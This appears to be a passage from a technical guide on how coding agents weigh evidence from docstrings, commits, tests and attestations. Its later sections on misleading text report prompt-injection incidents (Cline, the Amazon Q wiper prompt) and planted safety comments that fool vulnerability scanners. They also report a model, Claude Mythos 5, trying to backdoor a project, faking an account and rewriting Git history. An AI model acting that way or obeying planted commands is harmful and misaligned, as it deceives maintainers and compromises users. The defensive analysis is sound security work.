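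Few human programmers have written enough comments for anyone to measure their error rate, but a single model may have written millions across thousands of projects. Gong and colleagues found that some agents' pull-request descriptions mismatched the code far more often than others', so an agent's name might be better evidence of a claim's reliability than most people's names. The record of who wrote the claim would have to include the agent's version, and some uncertainty would still remain. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

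### Facts besides the author's name

Where a text is stored shows who could have put it there. Someone with permission to change the main branch usually had to approve any comment in its code, while a post in an issue thread usually needs no such approval. The agent can learn this without trusting any stated author name.

An agent can also learn from whether someone else reviewed the text. Given the merge rates Gong and colleagues found, learning that a pull request was merged multiplies the odds that its description fits the change by about 2.8. This figure may not apply to comments, which a reviewer may skip.

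It can be hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote something. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all 2,778 commits of a project that translated a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form, but Git's records mark only 788 (28.4%) as an agent's. Early in the project, agents ran on researchers' computers and committed under the researchers' names. *AgenTag* (2026) likewise says the account that submits a change doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote it.

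Software can't reliably identify agent-written commits that aren't marked as such. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed explicit marks of agent authorship from a collection of 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to recognise the agents' work. The clearest clue was the length of the commit message, with a typical median of 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When agents wrote a realistic 5.9% of the commits, at most 33.2% of the commits a detector flagged were by agents. A flag is therefore respectable evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 8, but two in three flagged commits had no agent's mark originally. Some of those may have been unmarked agent commits, so the detectors could be somewhat better than they appear.

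A commit also records which version of the code its text accompanied, which an agent needs to know to count later edits. This record can mislead after a rebase, in which a developer replays old commits on top of newer code. A docstring Ana wrote in January may then belong to a June snapshot she never saw. Git normally keeps the original author date and updates the committer date, so a long gap between the two is a warning.

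### Carrying the record to the reader

The simplest way to record a model's involvement is a trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* notes that some agents add trailers, some appear as the author, and some leave no mark. Attribution also depends on settings. Horikawa and colleagues report that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that the popular editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

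The student projects in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) had stricter rules. One trailer named the agent, or "none", and another named the specification that the commit implemented. If the agent trailer was missing and nothing else in the commit identified an agent, the researchers classed the author as undeclared, since an agent might still have written the text. A coding agent should treat missing trailers the same way.

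*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that routine Git operations can separate a trailer from its code. Developers often squash a branch, combining its commits into one, and the new message may omit the old trailers. They may also cherry-pick a commit onto another branch, or copy a few lines by hand and leave the message behind. The book recommends testing each of these operations before relying on a label, and displaying the label where people review the change so that they don't have to guess.

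The evidence for such labels comes from a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, which the book summarises. The 28 developers in the study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When told that code was machine-generated, they searched and checked more and repaired it better, but this took more mental effort. The study used short code fragments. Reviewers who see the label on almost every change may stop noticing it, and language models may react to it differently from people.

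#### Signed statements from the platform

An attestation is a statement bound by a signature to a key, and through the key to an identity. The industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, uses attestations to record how software came to be. SLSA (2025) introduced version 1.2, which extended the scheme to the writing and reviewing of source code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

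- At Level 1, the project uses version control.
- At Level 2, the hosting platform preserves the history and issues an attestation for each new revision, recording who made the change, when, and under which controls.
- At Level 3, the platform continuously enforces the project's own rules, for instance that tests must pass.
- At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

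An agent could use git blame to find the commit behind the docstring, then read that commit's attestation to learn whether a second person approved it. The attestation would be better evidence than an author string, because the platform identifies people by their logins and creates the record when the change is made.

However, the attestation covers a whole revision, and under SLSA, reviewers should consider at least its security-relevant properties, which wouldn't include the unit in a docstring. Approval also applies only to one repository and branch, so code copied elsewhere needs a new review. A project's level doesn't apply to revisions made before the project joined the scheme, which rules out most existing comments. The SLSA specification states that it doesn't cover code quality, and one of its principles is to "trust code, not individuals", since people make mistakes and lose control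 of their passwords.

#### Records of what an agent did

Kainan and Hershman propose an attestation for agents' work. A program beside the agent would log each session, including the prompts, the tool calls and their results. When somebody commits, the program would sign a statement that identifies the commit and contains a hash of each log. A later agent could find out whether the agent that wrote a docstring had opened the function it describes or had only read the README. Neither Git nor a review can show this.

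The format requires the name and version of the harness but makes the model's name optional. The signature reveals any edit to the statement but can't prevent someone from deleting it. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report any use of them in practice.

Even a complete log wouldn't show that a claim was well founded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish execution provenance from evidence tracing. Execution provenance records what happened in an agent's run and what influenced what, while evidence tracing records what supports each conclusion. If an agent writes a wrong docstring because it read a wrong README, the README influenced the docstring without supporting it. Among the 71 works they reviewed, they found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to conclusion, and few systems that protect their records against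 tampering. They collected these works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

The scientific software project that treats the human director as author also linked readable session logs to its development issues. Full logs are long, but the project found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. It suggests adding instructions to AGENTS.md to preserve the important ones. For the timeout, a useful summary would have to include how the agent checked the unit as well as the result, because "confirmed that the unit is milliseconds" could describe an agent that timed the function or one that read the README.

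## When agreement between artifacts counts as more evidence

In the timeout example, the docstring, the README and the name of a test all give the unit as milliseconds. Three programmers may each have checked the function, or one may have guessed and two others copied the guess. The agent reads the same words in both cases, but three separate checks would be much better evidence.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

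Bovens and Hartmann treat two sources as independent if, given the truth, one source's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. Suppose the unit is really seconds. Under the figures assumed earlier, a docstring like this one has a 15% chance of giving milliseconds. If the README is independent of the docstring, that chance stays at 15% whichever unit the README gives.

Independent reports still tend to agree, because they describe the same function. Before reading anything, an agent that thinks both units equally likely should assign a probability of 0.525 to the docstring giving milliseconds. After reading an independent README that gives milliseconds, it should raise that probability to 0.79. The README changes the probability only by changing how likely the agent thinks each unit is.

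For any two reports, independent or not:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × P(second, given the first, if the claim is true) / P(second, given the first, if the claim is false)

The agent can multiply the reports' likelihood ratios only if the reports are independent, because then the first report doesn't change the likelihood ratio of the second. Three independent reports, each with a ratio of 6, have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which turns even odds into 216 to 1, a probability of 0.995.

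Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a murder investigation to show how witnesses can lose their independence. One witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but that means little if the witnesses agreed on it beforehand, or if they all saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Similarly, programmers who have never spoken to each other can all make the same mistake by inferring a unit from one misleading variable name.

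People can also give real corroboration too little weight. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 people how likely it was that some missing cash had been stolen. If there had been a theft, one witness, Chris, would report it 95% of the time, and another, Alan, only 15% of the time. If there hadn't, each would still report one 10% of the time. Chris's report is 9.5 times as likely if the theft happened as if it didn't, and Alan's is 1.5 times as likely, so their separate reports together are 14.25 times as likely. Starting from even odds, Alan's support should raise the probability of theft from 0.90 to 0.93, but 34 of the 60 participants did not raise their estimates. An agent that ignored every weak source would make the same mistake.

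### Copies and possible copies

If the README's author copied the docstring, the README was certain to give milliseconds because the docstring did, whatever the real unit. Both probabilities in the fraction are then 1, so the README adds no evidence about the unit. If the test's author copied the docstring too, the odds stay at 6 to 1 and the probability at 0.86.

Usually the agent doesn't know whether someone copied. Suppose it gives the README a 0.8 chance of being a copy and a 0.2 chance of being independent. Once the docstring has given milliseconds, the chance that the README does too is:

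- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the unit is milliseconds
- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83 if the unit is seconds

The README therefore raises the odds by a factor of 0.98/0.83, or 1.18, from 6 to about 7.1. The probability rises from 0.86 to 0.88.

Even a small chance that reports share an origin limits how much they can establish, however many there are. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this limit for police line-ups, assuming a small chance that a badly run line-up steers every witness towards the suspect. If that chance is 1% and guilt starts out 50% likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely. If the chance is one in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

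In documentation also, unanimous agreement among many texts can be weaker evidence than agreement among a few. Suppose many texts in a large project give the timeout in milliseconds. There is a 1% chance that a generator wrote them all without checking the code, in which case they all say milliseconds with probability 0.5, whatever unit the code uses. Otherwise the texts are independent, and each says milliseconds with probability 0.9 if that is correct and 0.15 if it is not. Three texts then have a combined likelihood ratio of 87, compared with 216 if they were certain to be independent. The ratio peaks at 119 with four texts and falls to 25 with twenty. Twenty independent authors who were each right 90% of the time would probably include one or two who gave the wrong unit, so perfect agreement makes a generator more likely.

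An agent that doesn't know how its sources are related can average their likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them. Likelihood ratios are e-values, which are scores for evidence that average at most 1 when the claim is false. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 216 chance of scoring 216 or more. According to *E-values* (2019), the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. But if two of the three texts are copies and the unit is seconds, all three will give milliseconds 15% of the time, and an agent that multiplies their ratios of 6 will reach 216 every time they do. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) reports that when the scores may depend on each other in any way, averaging is essentially the best rule that treats them all alike. Here the average is 6. Averaging is cautious because it also discards any real corroboration.

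### When the code disagrees with the texts

Suppose the agent now calls the function with timeout=30 on a server that never answers, and the function waits 30 seconds. Assume the chance of this is 0.98 if the unit is seconds and 0.02 if it is milliseconds, so the observation favours seconds by 49 to 1. The second figure isn't zero because the agent might have called the wrong function, or some other 30-second limit might have been in force.

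The result depends on how the agent counted the texts. In this table, either the README and the test name are both copies of the docstring or neither is.

| Chance that the README and test name are copies | Probability of milliseconds before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

An agent that treated the three texts as independent would still be 82% sure that the unit was milliseconds after watching the function wait 30 seconds. The calculation is correct, but it starts from odds of 216 to 1, and a factor of 36 in those odds may come from counting the same docstring two extra times. The observation outweighs one report with a ratio of 6, but it doesn't outweigh three such reports.

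When a direct observation contradicts several texts, the agent should question both the observation and whether the texts are independent. If it initially put the chance of copying at 10%, the agreement between the texts and the contradicting run would together raise that chance to 51%. The estimate rises because three independent authors would rarely all get the unit wrong, while one author's mistake could easily be copied twice.

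To check the observation, the agent should change the value rather than repeat the same call, because another 30-second limit elsewhere would produce the same wait every time. If timeout=5 produces a five-second wait, another fixed limit can't be the explanation. If this second test also favours seconds by 49 to 1, even an agent that wrongly treated the texts as independent would lower its probability for milliseconds to 0.08.

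### Judging lineage

A report's *lineage* is the path from an original observation to the report. Reports with the same lineage count as one piece of evidence. A repository rarely records lineage, but its history and wording offer clues.

If someone added the docstring and the test in the same commit, both probably express that person's understanding of the function. They may well be right, especially if the same person wrote the function, but they are not independent evidence. Coding agents may make this more common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within a repository, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent had helped with it. Agent-assisted pull requests also added tests more often and modified existing ones less often.

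Agreement between texts that the same author wrote in different years is harder to judge. The author may have looked at the function again or repeated something from memory. If the commit that added the later text also changed the function, the author more likely looked again.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that a docstring generated from buggy code still derives from that code, even if the next tool sees only the docstring. If that tool then writes a test, the code, docstring and test may all agree, and all three may contain the original bug. Similarly, an instruction file that an agent drafted after reading the project's documentation may agree with the documentation because it repeats the same errors.

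Identical wording is an obvious sign of copying. Blasi, Stulova and colleagues (2021) describe RepliComment, a tool that found more than 11,000 copied comments, or parts of comments, in ten well-known Java projects. It classed over 1,300 of them as potentially critical. In Google's Guava library, for example, matchesAllOf() and matchesNoneOf() were both documented as returning true if every character matched, which is wrong for matchesNoneOf(). To decide which of two comments is the copy, RepliComment compares each with the words in its method's name and flags the one that fits less well as the likely copy. Blasi and colleagues inspected 412 of the tool's reports by hand and put its precision on critical cases at 79%.

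Two versions of a method that do the same job may need the same description, so repeated text isn't always suspicious. Different wording also doesn't prove that two descriptions are independent. A language model that summarises a docstring for a README will usually rephrase it, so a search for identical text would miss the connection.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copied from a third, and a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. The copying is detectable because the three databases share several wrong answers, which independent sources would seldom do.

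Their formulas show how large the difference can be. Suppose two authors are each right 90% of the time, there are ten plausible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of their statements. A shared wrong answer is then about 80 times as likely if one author copied from the other as if they worked independently, while a shared right answer is only 1.09 times as likely. If a timeout had only two possible units, a shared mistake about the unit would be about 8 times as likely. A misspelled function name that appears in both texts would be much stronger evidence of copying, because a name can be misspelled in many ways.

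Dong and colleagues also allow for authors who copy only part of what they write, and count anything a copier adds or corrects as that person's own contribution. If the README gives the same unit as the docstring but also a correct maximum value that the docstring omits, its author may have looked at the code. The agent could then lower the chance of copying from 0.8 to perhaps 0.4. By the same calculation, the README's ratio would rise from 1.18 to about 1.9.

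### When more varied evidence confirms less

Two independent sources are not always better evidence than one source reporting twice. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the idea that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to a function retrying seven times. Each stranger in an issue thread has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 0.1 chance of reporting seven. If two strangers report seven, the probability rises to 0.58. If one stranger reports seven twice, having counted afresh each time, it rises to 0.74. An unreliable stranger would have only a 0.01 chance of reporting seven both times, so the repetition suggests that this stranger is reliable.

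In their model, two matching reports from one source are better evidence than one from each of two sources when (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than 1/2, where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable source gives the same report. Here the product is 0.72. For a typical docstring author, with r at 0.7 and a at 0.5, it is 0.15. Agreement between two such authors would have a likelihood ratio of 32, compared with about 10 for one author who checked twice.

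The exception depends on treating unreliable sources as random. Claveau (2013) objected to this in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and assumed instead that they have a fixed bias. An unreliable stranger who reported seven once would then always report seven, so a second report from the same stranger would add nothing and the probability would be only 0.28. The two strangers would still bring it to 0.58, as the thesis predicts. Claveau's assumption seems closer to how people behave, since someone who has misread a constant will probably misread it again. Random error better describes a flaky test, which passes or fails by chance.

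Claveau then treated independence as a matter of degree and found new exceptions. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's measure was inconsistent and that the new exceptions disappear with a simpler measure. The original exceptions remain. Landes also reports exceptions in a model where reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and unreliable ones tend to report positively.

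None of this gives an agent a reason to treat copies as additional evidence. In the example, the stranger's second report is valuable only because it comes from a fresh count.

### What running code and tests can settle

An agent that runs the function learns what this version of the code does with the inputs it tried. A call with timeout=30 shows which unit the function uses for ordinary values, but not what happens with timeout=0, which some libraries treat as "wait forever".

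The run also doesn't show what the programmers meant the function to do. The commit message helps because it records a deliberate change to seconds, and the run confirms that the function now uses them. The agent only needs to know the function's actual behaviour to make the program wait one minute, but it also needs to know what the project intended to decide whether to edit the docstring or the function.

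A test that ran and passed is evidence for what it asserts, but not for its name. Suppose test_timeout_is_milliseconds replaces the network code with a mock (a stand-in) and asserts that the mock receives the number 30. The test will pass whether the timeout is in seconds or milliseconds, so its likelihood ratio for milliseconds is 1. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Tests with mocks are informative about the real program only if the mocks behave like the components they replace.

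The agent can check whether a test depends on the unit by temporarily changing the code to the other unit and rerunning the test. If the test still passes, its result is no evidence about the unit. Mutation testing is a systematic version of this check. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) made tens of thousands of small changes to code from 145 pull requests in three large Python projects. Of the changes that at least one test could detect, the projects' own tests missed 22% in SciPy, 26% in Qiskit and 79% in pandas. These rates imply that, as evidence that a fault of this kind is absent, a passing run has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in SciPy, 3.8 in Qiskit and 1.3 in pandas.

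Tests written from the code itself can be misleading. Charoosaei and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write tests for code containing faults that the projects' tests had missed, without showing it the correct version. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test asserted that an ordinary call should raise an error.

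A test like this passes until somebody fixes the bug, then fails, and an agent that trusts it might undo the fix. When the researchers followed these tests through later pull requests, 83% to 91% still enforced their faults at the end. The researchers chose artificial faults that existing tests had missed, so the figures don't measure how often generated tests are wrong in ordinary code. They do show that a test written to pass on the current code can't be evidence that the code is correct.

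A test is more independent if its author works from a requirement and hasn't seen the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried this with five language models and ten real bugs. The models' checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But the researchers had written the requirements after comparing the buggy and corrected code, so the models had clearer descriptions than most projects could supply.

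### Checking a repository's norms

An agent that wants to follow a project's conventions has to combine many texts and code examples, some of them with a shared lineage. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, present RepoNorm, a tool that does this before the agent starts a task. A norm here is a requirement, recommendation or convention for how contributors should change the project. RepoNorm works as follows:

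1. It looks for stated norms in contribution guides, configuration files and similar sources. A language model extracts each rule and its conditions, and the tool checks that the supporting quotation really exists. A separate check asks whether the text supports the whole rule. "For new tests, use pytest" doesn't support a rule about existing tests.
2. It looks for unstated norms in the code. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, the filters "first" and "random" both return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. This suggests that every filter that turns a list into a single value should do so.
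3. It searches for counterexamples. The tool lists all the functions in the relevant file, and a model examines them, or a sample if there are too many. The filters "last", "min" and "max" fit the rule, but "sum" normally returns zero and "join" returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that pick an element from the list. It doesn't count "min" and "max" as independent support, because they share a helper function.
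4. If a question remains, it searches the project's history for a specific answer, such as whether developers kept this behaviour when they reorganised the filters. It doesn't count relocated code and the commit that moved it as two pieces of evidence.
5. A model judges the evidence without seeing the overall verdict from the earlier stage. Fixed rules then accept the norm, reject it or set it aside for review. Acceptance requires support in the current repository, and rejection requires current evidence against the norm. History can't decide either way on its own.

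The accepted norms, with their conditions and evidence, go into files arranged by the part of the project they apply to. Agents can consult these files as they work.

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks from six Python projects and compared it with no extra guidance and with CodeWiki, a tool that generates general documentation. Compliance is the average share of applicable norms that the agent followed. Contribution norms cover accompanying work such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

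| Model | Compliance with all norms, without and with RepoNorm | Compliance with contribution norms | Tasks passing all functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 59.5% → 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 44.6% → 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% |

The gains in compliance were clear for all three models, but the gains on functional tests could have been due to chance. CodeWiki changed overall compliance by less than two percentage points in either direction, so extra text alone doesn't explain RepoNorm's results. Most of the improvement was in work that functional tests don't check. In one Jinja task, an agent without RepoNorm passed all 171 functional checks but left out a changelog entry that the contribution guide required.

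Even with RepoNorm, agents seldom met every requirement. DeepSeek passed all the functional tests and followed every applicable norm in 10 of the 121 tasks, up from 4. Across the three models, agents with RepoNorm used about a third more tokens and a quarter more time.

RepoNorm's caution makes its norms fairly accurate but leaves many out. In a sample of 300 accepted entries, a language model judged 86% correct in every detail. But the accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms the researchers had identified as relevant to the tasks, and at least partly covered 39%. When an automated reviewer admitted more of the uncertain candidates, full coverage rose to 52.5% and accuracy fell to 75%.

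He and colleagues didn't test the parts of RepoNorm separately, so nobody knows how much its treatment of shared origins contributed. They ran each task once per model and condition, on fairly small projects. The norm files can also go out of date when the project changes. An agent that treated them as independent confirmation of the contribution guide would be counting the guide twice.

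## Text written to mislead

Most of the errors discussed so far were honest mistakes. A careless programmer sometimes gets the unit in a docstring wrong, but is still more likely to write "milliseconds" when the unit is milliseconds than when it is seconds. Someone who wants readers to believe the unit is milliseconds will write "milliseconds" in both cases. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are then close to 1, and so is the ratio.

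The agent seldom knows which sort of writer it is dealing with, so it has to average over both. Let d be the probability that the writer is dishonest, meaning someone who would have made this claim whatever the facts. With the earlier figures of 0.9 and 0.15 for honest writers:

likelihood ratio = (0.9(1 − d) + d) / (0.15(1 − d) + d)

If there is a 1% chance that the writer is dishonest, the ratio falls from 6 to 0.901/0.1585, or 5.7. If the chance is 20%, the ratio falls to 0.92/0.32, or 2.9, and an agent that started with even odds would be 74% sure that the unit is milliseconds instead of 86%. The same calculation works for the comment "retries seven times", which had a ratio of about 24.

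| Chance that the writer is dishonest | Ratio for the docstring | Ratio for "retries seven times" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 18 |
| 5% | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The comment about retries loses its advantage quickly, because someone who wants readers to believe there are seven retries will write seven every time. If the chance of a dishonest writer is d, the ratio can't exceed 1/d, because a false claim appears at least that often. If that chance is 1%, even the most specific claim has a ratio of at most 100.

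### Which claims people lie about

Hardly anyone gains by lying about the unit of a timeout, so d is probably tiny for that docstring, as it probably is for comments in general. But an agent that used the general figure for every comment would underestimate d for some of them, because people who set out to deceive choose which claims to make.

Suppose an attacker planted ten of a project's 100,000 comments. The chance d that a random comment is dishonest is one in 10,000, which would leave a ratio of 6 almost unchanged. But suppose all ten are claims that some code is safe or has already been reviewed, and the project has only 200 such comments. For those 200, d is 5% and the ratio drops to 4.7. If 20 of the 200 concern code that handles passwords, and eight of the planted comments are among them, d is 40% for those 20 and the ratio is 1.9. The agent should therefore ask who would gain if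 it believed this particular claim about this code.

A reassuring comment can even be evidence that code is unsafe. Suppose honest programmers write comments calling the code safe beside 20% of their safe passages and 5% of their unsafe ones, so that such a comment is four times as likely beside safe code. Suppose also that attackers wrote a fifth of the unsafe passages and none of the safe ones, and always added a reassuring comment. Such comments then appear beside 24% of all unsafe passages (0.8 × 5% + 20%) and 20% of safe ones. The ratio falls from 4 to 0.83, so an agent that reads the comment should become slightly more worried. These figures are invented, and attackers are surely much rarer in most projects. But attackers have a particular reason to write reassuring comments where they have hidden flaws, so the errors in comments aren't random.

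The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a deceiver who chose claims in this way. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a real project. When challenged, it used a fake account to vouch for itself and rewrote the Git history. It was trying to convince the project's human maintainers, but an agent reading the discussion later would have seen the same text. The second account would have looked like corroboration, although both accounts' statements came from the same source. The rewritten history would have made even the order of commits unreliable.

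People who aren't attackers can also benefit from misleading a reader. A contributor who wants a change accepted has some reason to write that it passes every test, even if they didn't run them all. Most such statements are probably honest, but they are more likely to be dishonest than remarks that don't benefit their author.

### Claims and commands

Planted text may contain a false claim for the agent to believe, such as that a function checks its input, or a command for it to obey, such as to run a program or stop a review. Security researchers call planted commands prompt injection.

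The usual defence is to treat repository text as data. The harness marks everything that came from a file as material to examine and tells the model to take instructions only from the user and the system prompt. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) reports that Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding security flaws, gives this rule to every model it runs. A planted command works only if the agent mistakes it for a legitimate instruction, so it fails if the model follows the rule.

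A planted claim can mislead an agent even if the agent follows the rule to treat repository text as data rather than instructions. Agents reason from data, such as the unit given in a docstring. An agent can recognise that a comment has no authority over it and still conclude from the comment that a function checks its input, because the rule doesn't cover whether the comment is true.

The rule of treating repository text as data also can't cover instruction files. The harness loads these files so that the agent will obey them, and treating them as mere data would make them useless. Someone who can edit one can therefore plant a command that the rule doesn't guard against, so protection has to come from controlling who can edit these files.

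### Two incidents

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had a serious case of redirection through an issue thread. In December 2025 it set up an automatic workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new issue on the company's GitHub project. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could therefore use an issue to make Claude run whatever code the attacker chose. The workflow had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with another workflow that had access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

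The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, and Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. On 17 February somebody used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The version was available for about eight hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states that the unknown attacker reportedly obtained the key by exploiting the agent.

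Cline withdrew the release, published a corrected one and revoked the key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline also changed its publishing process to support OpenID Connect, a standard that lets the process prove its identity each time instead of relying on a stored key.

The other incident involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025 an attacker committed malicious content to the public repository of its extension for Visual Studio Code, and the content reached users in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), citing the news site 404 Media, describes it as a wiper prompt, which tells an assistant to destroy data. By then people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that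 a syntax error stopped the malicious content from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. AWS traced the commit to an access token whose permissions were too broad. It replaced the credentials, removed the content, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0.

In both the Amazon Q and Cline cases, the planted text was a command, and the fixes mainly restricted access rather than changing how a model reads. AWS limited who could write to the repository. Cline removed the agent that strangers could reach and made its publishing keys harder to steal. These measures work even if the next model is just as easy to redirect. The Amazon Q case also shows that text isn't necessarily trustworthy because it is stored in the project's own repository, since the attacker's commit went into that repository and then into an official release.

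A discovery in August 2026 came closer to a planted claim, although the misleading text was accidental. Many companies now publish documentation on their websites for AI agents to read. Researchers examined 8,265 of these files across 6,214 web domains. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that on 120 of the domains, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Some names were probably typing errors, and others belonged to packages that had since been renamed. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) counts 227 such install commands. The researchers registered some of the missing names and published packages under them that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few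 dozen more followed.

An attacker could have registered the same names. The documentation would then have led agents to malicious software even though the attacker had no part in writing it, and agents could not have detected the danger by judging whether the documentation was honest. TechRadar recommends that companies correct their documentation and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. The second measure would only partly help, because an agent asked to install a product needs the package's name and may look it up in the documentation even if it doesn't treat the documentation as instructions.

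### Planted statements that code is safe

The clearest evidence on planted claims comes from AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities, where one false reassurance can determine the result. Evron, who maintains two such tools, examined them and ten others. Most of the study concerns flaws that the surrounding software loses before or after the model processes the code, but it also covers comments that lead the model to dismiss a flaw it would otherwise report.

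Evron tested RepoAudit on code with a safety comment planted beside a real vulnerability that an attacker could reach. In one of three runs, the tool dismissed the vulnerability and left it out of its report. So this can happen, but with only three runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 90%.

Evron also cites two larger studies from 2026, with very different results. Thornton tested eight models and found that comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on whether the models found vulnerabilities, although in 28 cases a comment did lead to a miss. Sun, Oprea and Wong found that planted text changed between 55% and 99% of correct vulnerability detections into verdicts that the code was harmless.

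Evron attributes the difference in results to what each text targeted. Thornton's comments gave the model reasons to think the code was safe, and a model that can read the code can see that the reasons are bad. The text in the other study targeted the way a tool reads the model's answer. If this is right, the larger effect doesn't measure how readily models believe claims, and the fix belongs in the software that handles the answer. This remains Evron's interpretation, because the studies also used different programming languages, models and test sets, and nobody has compared the two kinds of text under the same conditions.

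Thornton's two findings are also compatible. The comments could cause misses in some cases and make the model check more carefully in others, leaving the average unchanged. Some of the misses might also have occurred without the comments, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

When an agent reads code written by strangers, the 28 misses matter more than the average. The average counts every result from comments that researchers chose in advance. An attacker needs to get only one vulnerability through, can choose where to put the comment, and can often study the tool beforehand because many are public. The lack of an overall effect is reassuring for ordinary code, where misleading comments about safety are mostly accidental, but less reassuring when the same person wrote both the comment and the flaw.

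### Dismissing a finding only on evidence from the code

Evron recommends that tools keep the code they examine separate from their instructions and never dismiss a finding (a suspected vulnerability) because of a comment alone. Two of the 12 tools already have rules against trusting comments this way. Codex Security dismisses a finding only when the source code provides evidence against it, and VulnHunter, from the bank Capital One, specifically checks for misplaced trust in comments before it dismisses anything.

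Suppose an agent suspects that a function passes unchecked input to a database, and a comment says that the calling function has already checked it. Under this rule, the agent opens the calling function and looks for the check. If the check is there and covers the dangerous cases, the agent dismisses the finding and cites the check. Otherwise, it keeps the finding. The comment helps the agent know where to look, even when the agent gives it no weight as evidence. If someone planted the comment, the agent has wasted a little time reading another function.

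The rule needs to apply only to claims that code is safe. If a comment warns that a function is unsafe, the agent can open a finding without proof, because it will examine the code anyway. People who hide vulnerabilities want less scrutiny, so they have little reason to plant warnings, except perhaps to bury a real problem among false ones.

The rule's drawback is that it also disregards honest comments about things the code doesn't show. A comment might say that only administrators can write to a certain file, or that another company's server rejects oversized requests before they arrive. Nothing in the repository can confirm either statement, so the finding stays open however reliable the author is. If 95 of 100 such comments are true, following the rule means keeping 95 false alarms to catch five real vulnerabilities. Somebody has to review all 100 findings, and an agent that tries to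 fix them may add pointless checks or break behaviour that other programs rely on.

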